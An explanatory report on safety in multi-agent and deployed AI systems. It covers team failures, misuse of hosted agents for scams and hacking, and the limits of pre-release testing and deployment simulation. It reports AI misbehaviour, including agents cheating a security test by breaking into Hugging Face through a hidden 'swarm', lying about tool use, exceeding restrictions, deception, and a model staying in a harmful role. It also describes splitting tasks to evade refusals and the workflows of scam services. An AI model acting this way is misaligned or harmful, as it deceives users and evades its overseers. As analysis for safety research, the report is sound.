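*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to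 choose between saving more lives and staying within the budget.

The teams saved more money than single agents, but their programs caught fewer sepsis cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So an operator can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task.

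Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when a crowd watches an accident and each person expects someone else to call an ambulance. The teams' transcripts on the sepsis task fit this description. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for about 84% of the gap. For the news recommender, the link was much weaker.

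Many obvious remedies failed. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety goals for the whole system, and one named agent had the job of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

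A sensible company would run a human team that way, which makes the result easier to believe. The original teams were also badly organised by human standards, because the eight programmers could not talk to each other and a manager gave each of them one piece of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams at least had a common goal. When everyone has a personal agent, the agents have different goals and still have to share calendars, budgets and restaurant bookings. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent that could message the others with having one agent, the coordinator, serve everybody. The table shows the results for two models in three of the paper's four settings.

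| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

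In the computing setting, larger groups did worse partly because most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so training agents only to raise the group's total might well teach them to interfere with other users' jobs.

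The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, in some cases for a medical reason. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the message reached its input. When a simple platform rule blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they just tried again.

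A coordinator needs to know what everyone wants, and people often won't agree to share that. Ana and Ben work for different firms, and neither would let the other's agent run both calendars, so remedies that keep the agents separate are more useful. At the clinic, three clear instructions about how to book urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's rate. The coordinator might also have improved with those instructions, but the result suggests that much of the problem was a lack of clear rules.

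Rules can also do harm. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three agents had to pool enough resources to reach a target, and a rule decided who would be eliminated if they fell short. Changing only that rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for all seven models. With GPT-5.1, naming the poorest agent as the one who would lose raised its elimination rate from 22% to 81%, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The game is stylised and most of the models are older, but the result is a good reason to test an operator's rules as well as the agents.

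### Do these failures happen outside the laboratory?

One fair objection is that the researchers created the conditions for most of these failures themselves. They planted the cheats, gave agents goals that nobody could meet and told three agents to rewrite the same program in different languages. The 94% in Vaid's study is the share of agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. How often this happens in practice also depends on how often accepted cheats turn up in real work, which nobody has measured. Nobody has measured how often the conditions for the worm or the sabotage arise in real work either.

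Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was the largest uncontrolled experiment of this kind. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and published manifestos against humanity, but people seem to have been behind most of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. Li also looked at the timing of posts, because an agent that wakes on a timer posts at regular intervals. Of the agents with enough posts to judge, 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 55% posted irregularly enough to suggest that people were prompting them. Irregular timing is imperfect evidence of human prompting, but none of the six famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

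The agents also barely interacted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. It found that 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. In the spreading model, *kp* was probably well below 1 for almost every idea on the site. The security company Zenity Labs likewise found no evidence of large-scale autonomous collaboration. These findings count against the more dramatic fears about societies of agents, at least for the models of early 2026.

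Moltbook was still a dangerous place for an agent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 18% of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of those were labeled manipulative rhetoric, a category the classifier probably overcounted. A better guide is the 1.5% of all posts that were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords. An agent that read 50 random posts a day would have seen at least one of these on about half of days. Some agents did act on what they read. When Zenity Labs posted harmless test requests, agents in many places carried them out.

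Moltbook's instructions influenced the agents far more than their conversations did. Each agent fetched a file from the site every half hour and followed the steps in it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents obeyed new limits at once, and that a redesign of the file in March halved daily posts. Anyone who took over the file could have reached most of the agents within half an hour, without persuading any of them to pass on a message.

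Agents have also coordinated outside Moltbook without anyone planning it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. The agents set up a hidden message board, shared ways to break in and called themselves a "swarm". One of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same, which is close to what Vaid observed. Instances of Mythos 5 also coordinated through public code repositories during the British institute's security tests, the same tests in which a model pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

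These cases show that such behaviour can occur without researchers planting it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models that refused less often. Anderson also points out that the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it. Nobody has a comparable record for everyday agents, partly because messages between companies are hard to trace.

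## How are hosted agents misused?

Sometimes an agent's operators want to use it to do harm. They don't need to hijack the agent, and training it to follow its operators more faithfully only makes it more useful to them. The best-documented cases are fraud carried out through conversation and break-ins to computer systems.

### What an agent adds for a wrongdoer

People misuse hosted agents mainly for their labour. Fraudsters have sent mass emails for decades, but someone has to reply when a recipient asks why the bank needs a password. A person can hold only a few of these conversations at once, while an agent can hold thousands, at any hour and in most languages.

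Agents also make it easier to split a job into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. These are ordinary office tasks, but together they were a plan to get European goods past trade controls. A human assistant doing all of this would probably have realised what it was for, but a model that sees one part per session is much less likely to.

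Models also refuse less reliably when a harmful task is split into parts. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building spyware, but its safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over smaller sessions. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) found the same weakness in laboratory tests of an agent that wrote scam calls and adapted them to simulated victims.

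### Phone fraud in the laboratory

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) was the first test of whether an agent could carry out a whole phone scam. The researchers gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and ran five scams five times each. They played victims who believed whatever the agent told them. They used real services such as Gmail and Bank of America, and counted a bank transfer as a success only if the money moved.

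The agents succeeded in 9 of the 25 scam calls, or 36%. The success rate ranged from 20% for the bank transfer, which took 26 actions and about three minutes, to 60% for stealing a Gmail login. A successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average. Many failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password.

The study included only 25 calls, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The figure is also out of date, since current models handle websites far better than GPT-4o did. A bigger limitation is that the study didn't test persuasion, because the victims had already agreed to be fooled. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that models would be good at persuasion, but those experiments involved changing people's minds about topics like the monarchy, which is a different task from getting their bank passwords.

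Scam calls cost so little that an agent doesn't need to be very persuasive. The gift card scam took 86 seconds and cost 17 cents, so a call that ended after 20 seconds would have cost about 4 cents. A thousand of these short calls would cost about $40, plus phone charges. If one person in a thousand believed the caller, and the agent then completed the scam 36% of the time, each theft would cost the scammer about $110.

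But human callers can also cost very little. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cryptocurrency investment scams are largely the work of criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run them. For those groups, an agent's advantage is probably speed and scale more than lower labor costs.

### Phone fraud in use

In 2024 Fang and colleagues knew of no wide use of autonomous voice scams, but by April 2026 criminals could buy a service that runs them. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, which is sold on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. ATHR sends fake security alerts that contain a phone number. When a recipient calls, an AI agent follows a ten-part script, poses as security staff and tries to get a login code. ATHR also provides fake login pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase.

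ATHR shows that someone thinks automated phone fraud is good enough to sell, but how well it works is unknown. Abnormal AI, which sells protection against this kind of email, published no count of victims or losses. A dashboard screenshot showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but some could have been tests or calls that people handled. ATHR also includes a workspace for human callers, which suggests that its buyers don't trust the AI with every call.

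The best-documented case of agents deceiving people at scale involves text rather than phone calls. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that promised users real people and charged them to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. Matching that output would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours every day.

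The scheme employed about one person for every three AI personas to make video calls and follow users on social media, which convinced suspicious customers that the app was genuine. Within a single conversation, the scheme looked like ordinary roleplay. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, but it stayed in character.

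### How much money people lose

The latest official loss figures, for 2025, are the first to count AI separately. The FBI released them in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime.

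Investment scams made up $632 million of the reported AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, get a lot of attention but so far account for just over $5 million, or less than 1%.

These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI points out that many victims never learn that AI was involved. But a complaint can mention AI because the scammer used a fake photo, even though the scam might have worked without it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's number. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion figure is not separate evidence about AI.

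The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostors in 2025, whether or not they used AI. Some of the costliest cases began with a fake security alert, the approach ATHR automates. But scammers made contact most often by text message, and the largest total losses began on social media, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. None of these sources gives separate figures for money taken by agents and money taken by people using AI pictures and scripts.

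### Break-ins to computer systems

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

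That percentage measures work, but people still made the important decisions, choosing the targets and approving each move from scouting to attack to theft. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and letting it continue. Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims.

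The attackers had divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anderson counts this as a failure of Anthropic's monitoring, which did miss the campaign at first. In mid-September, sustained activity over many requests exposed the group. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities.

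The table compares that campaign with three that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | Targets | What they got | What the AI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 companies and agencies | Access to a handful | 80% to 90% of the tactical work |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and drone technology | Some work at every stage, while people chose the targets |
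| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer | Searched for software flaws while its owners were away |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Access to at least 14 | Scouted targets and reviewed code under one person's direction |

The last two rows are probably the most important. In the past, a state could hire a team of hackers but a lone activist couldn't. Anthropic found that none of these operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack. AI made familiar kinds of attack cheaper, which makes more organisations worth attacking.

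But more automation doesn't always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about two-thirds of them had used AI to write attack tools such as malware. Neither sample includes people Anthropic didn't catch.

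### What a provider can do about it

Because a provider sees requests from all its customers, it can follow one suspicious request to a whole network, which the seller of an installed program couldn't do. In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a grant application for risky research on a virus. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. (Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.)

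A provider that finds misuse can suspend the accounts and warn others. After the dating app case, Anthropic passed its findings to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps, and to the AI companies whose models had edited the photos and suggested replies. No single company could see the whole scheme, so sharing findings is valuable, and it doesn't burden honest customers.

Providers can also check customers' identities. Anthropic can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Stricter checks for everyone would catch more people, but they would make millions of honest users hand over documents and might not stop professional criminals. One criminal group in Anthropic's report was already mass-producing accounts that had passed the identity checks of financial exchanges and online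 marketplaces.

Limits on volume have a similar weakness. A cap on messages would limit a scammer with one account, but large operations have thousands. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fake accounts. That is an average of under 900 a day per account, which a busy programming agent could easily reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

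Stolen access is even harder to deal with, because the account belongs to an innocent customer. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month on other people's access keys. Suspending those accounts stops the attack but also cuts off their owners, whose own agents may be in the middle of a task.

Bans delay attackers, though sometimes not for long. The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

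### The move to open-weight models

Someone who keeps getting banned can switch to an open-weight model on a rented server, where the model's developer has no control over it. Anderson notes that such models rely on refusals for protection and remain highly vulnerable to misuse. Some people in Anthropic's cases had already moved in this direction. A military researcher in China ran a private model alongside Claude, and a weapons group in Yemen had built simulation tools that no longer needed Claude.

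A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The same report gives the previous model's score as 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

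Removing more hacking knowledge would be difficult, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a customer's code has most of the skills needed to exploit the same flaw in someone else's. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower test score to make misuse harder. But developers can't recall copies of a model's weights, and anyone who has a copy can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

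Enforcement by providers is still useful. Criminals go to great lengths to reach hosted models, which suggests that open-weight models aren't as good. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never got. Keeping such people on weaker models for some months gives defenders time to repair their software with the stronger ones.

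That delay offers less protection against phone fraud. Fang and colleagues' agents ran on GPT-4o, which open-weight models surpassed long ago, so a scammer who loses a hosted account can probably carry on with little loss of quality. He still needs phone numbers and somewhere to receive the money, so phone companies and banks may be able to stop him after the AI provider no longer can.

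## Why does testing before release miss later failures?

Companies test their models for misuse and many other faults before release, but some failures appear only once the public starts using a model. An early example is Tay, a chatbot for young Americans that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, some repeated from users and others its own. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, and on 25 March its head of research, Peter Lee, said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

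According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft ran stress tests and user studies on its chatbot Tay and installed filters, and its similar chatbot XiaoIce had 40 million users in China. Microsoft's Peter Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". XiaoIce's popularity was probably weak evidence that Tay was safe, because millions of people chatting normally don't show what happens when a few try to corrupt a bot.

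The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a better-documented case. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

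OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a new model generally did well on automatic tests of maths, coding and chat. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the model. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

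That trial was close to useless for detecting this fault. OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to please users this way will pass a trial that measures whether they like it. OpenAI also suspects that several changes that each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together.

### What a clean test can rule out

Even a well-designed test can miss a rare failure. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations and testers try *n* independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 10,000 and *p* = 3 in 10,000, that chance is about 5%. So when testers see no failures in 10,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

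Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the limit is about 3/*n*. The table applies it to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Test conversations, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Failures per day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
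| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A test of 10,000 conversations that finds no failures can't distinguish a true rate of zero from 30,000 failures a day. The test in the last row would need as many conversations as three full days of traffic. The limits in the table are also correct only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, all the limits double.

Testers need far fewer conversations to find failures they already know about, because they can pick conversations likely to cause them. If a set of difficult prompts makes a failure 1,000 times more likely, 10,000 of those prompts will produce as many failures, on average, as 10 million ordinary ones. This is the main reason safety tests consist largely of difficult cases. But nobody can write difficult prompts for a failure that nobody has thought of, and difficult prompts don't show how often a failure will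 happen in ordinary use. Companies also don't always test for the failures they know about. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but its release process had no test for it.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They use the GPT-4o update as an example.

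### How real use differs from the tests

The rule of three works only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and for agents they often don't.

Users adapt to a model after its release. Attackers share whatever works, as they did with Tay, and honest users change what they ask for. If Ana discovers that a new model reads contracts well, she will start giving it contracts, which she never gave the old one. A test built from last year's requests would contain few contracts.

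An agent's tools also change after release. If an operator can connect an agent to any of 30 tools, there are 435 possible pairs and more than a billion possible combinations. A developer can test each tool and some of the pairs, but an operator may connect the agent to a combination that nobody has tried, or to a tool that didn't exist during testing.

As an agent accumulates memories, it becomes different from the one that was tested. After six months, Ana's agent has hundreds of notes about her, some wrong, while an agent in a test usually starts with an empty memory or a short invented one. OpenAI found that users' saved memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. Testing one agent alone also misses failures that arise only in groups of agents.

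Researchers have made some tests more realistic. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, found that none of 24 earlier safety tests combined real tools, repeated interaction with users, and both honest and malicious users. They built 356 tasks that did. The agents worked with real files, a browser and a command line inside a sealed environment, and simulated colleagues sometimes tried to mislead them. In tasks where the agent reached a point at which it could do harm, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely 49% of the time and o3-mini 73%.

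Those models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the study's other results are still useful. In 35% to 49% of the tasks, the agent failed before it reached the dangerous part, for example because it couldn't download a file. A less capable agent can therefore look safe in a test, and a more capable one may do more harm because it gets further.

The choice of grader also made a large difference. The 73% for o3-mini came from a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, while a program that checked only the final state of the computer found harm in 32%. Only the first figure includes harmful attempts that failed, so a company that reported just one of the two could give a misleading picture of the agent.

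### When the model knows it is a test

A model can behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It undermines testing, and running more trials can't fix the problem, because even a million clean results are weak evidence of safety if the model behaves differently with real users.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed the model complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

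A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how it was being overseen or graded. They found such passages in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

A well-behaved model could recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else, but testers can't easily tell whether a model is doing so. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned.

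Evaluation awareness weakens good test results as evidence much more than bad ones. A model that deceives people even when it suspects it is being tested will probably deceive them in real use too.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, is the most promising response to several of these problems. It means replaying past conversations with a new model and counting what goes wrong.

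1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes information that identifies the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of fault, and graders count the known ones. The rate of each fault is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same graders count faults in real conversations, which shows how good the forecasts were.

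Suppose Ana exchanged twenty messages with ChatGPT last month while comparing two insurance policies. The new model receives those messages and writes its own next reply, which Ana never sees. If the reply invents a clause that neither policy contains, the grader counts a fabricated fact. The test covers insurance even though nobody had to think of it as a topic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Graders tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The forecasts of how often these behaviours would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

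The simulation also greatly reduced evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The similarity is unsurprising, because everything up to the last reply came from a real person.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts on which earlier models failed, were correct in 7 (54%). With so few cases, the simulation's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. Nine of the 13 predictions were retrospective. The other four were for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts OpenAI had registered in advance, and all four were correct.

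Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the forecasts they finally scored were the new ones, which did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

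The table gives the forecasts for six of the 20 behaviours, including some of the best and worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
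| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive. Lying about tools roughly tripled, and a company that had seen this forecast before release could have worked on the problem. The largest error is in the last row, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. At 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the 1,700 forecast. The error for emotional reliance is smaller but more worrying, because the simulation suggested a slight improvement and the problem more than doubled.

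Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a forecast that nothing would change. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Of the 20, 11 changed in rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer on 8 of those. This favours the simulation, because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change a lot.

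Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix these differences more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

The simulation might also find faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it without this method. The researchers later simulated that release and found that their automatic audit would have caught the fault before release. This is one success, with a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

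### What the simulation can't see

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a fault at that rate would occur at least 500 times a day, since each conversation has at least one reply. Unknown faults have to be more common to be caught reliably. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kind of misalignment, but Williams and colleagues had designed it to reliably catch only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies.

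For catastrophic failures, even one in 200,000 is far too common. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations and OpenAI simulates a million. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, OpenAI's simulation would have a more than 90% chance of missing it, yet it would happen about ten times a day across 100 million daily conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million conversations, and the grader would then have to recognise it.

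The method also simulates only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't improve the forecasts much. That may be true of the faults they tracked, but a delusion that builds up over forty messages depends on how the user responds to each reply. A replay can't show how Ana would have answered the new model.

The 1.3 million conversations also did not include business accounts, the programming agent Codex, conversations with attached files, or anything that reached the models through other companies' software, so the main results are about ordinary chat and leave out a lot of what agents do.

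### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. If a new model replays the day Ana's agent emailed Ben, it might send Ben a second email. Giving the model no tools would be safe, but then it couldn't do the task.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, for example, the simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. The researchers gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time of the task, examples of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some services. They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4.

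To measure realism, a model was shown pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. With a perfect simulation, the figure would be 50%. The replays forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

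This is good evidence that simulated tools can work for programming, where a copy of the code is usually enough to determine what a command would do. Other jobs may be harder. There is no copy of Ben's mood or of a hotel's remaining rooms, so once the new model does something the old one never did, the simulated result is a guess about what would have happened.

Outsiders also can't see OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. It worked surprisingly well for ordinary chat, with forecasts usually within a factor of about three of the true rate. For the six kinds of fault most relevant to agents, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Independent testers can therefore use public data to check a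 chatbot, but they don't yet have the data to check an agent this way.

### Long tasks

Small risks add up over a long task or conversation, so a short test can miss them. If each step independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a test with 20 steps would cause harm 0.2% of the time, but a task with 2,000 steps would do so 18% of the time. Long tasks also bring problems that short ones don't, such as the agent forgetting an instruction from hours earlier.

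OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods exceeded its restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not captured. This happened during limited use inside the company, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added monitors that follow the whole trajectory. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious breach in the several weeks before it published the account in July.

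The pause worked as intended, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing episode. There is less evidence that the repair worked, because the company gave no failure rates and replaying old incidents mostly tests whether the same failures would recur. The next model may work for even longer and fail in ways that the new tests don't cover either.

### When tests do stop a release

Defenders of testing can point to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,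 and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is the kind of work where these faults do the most damage.

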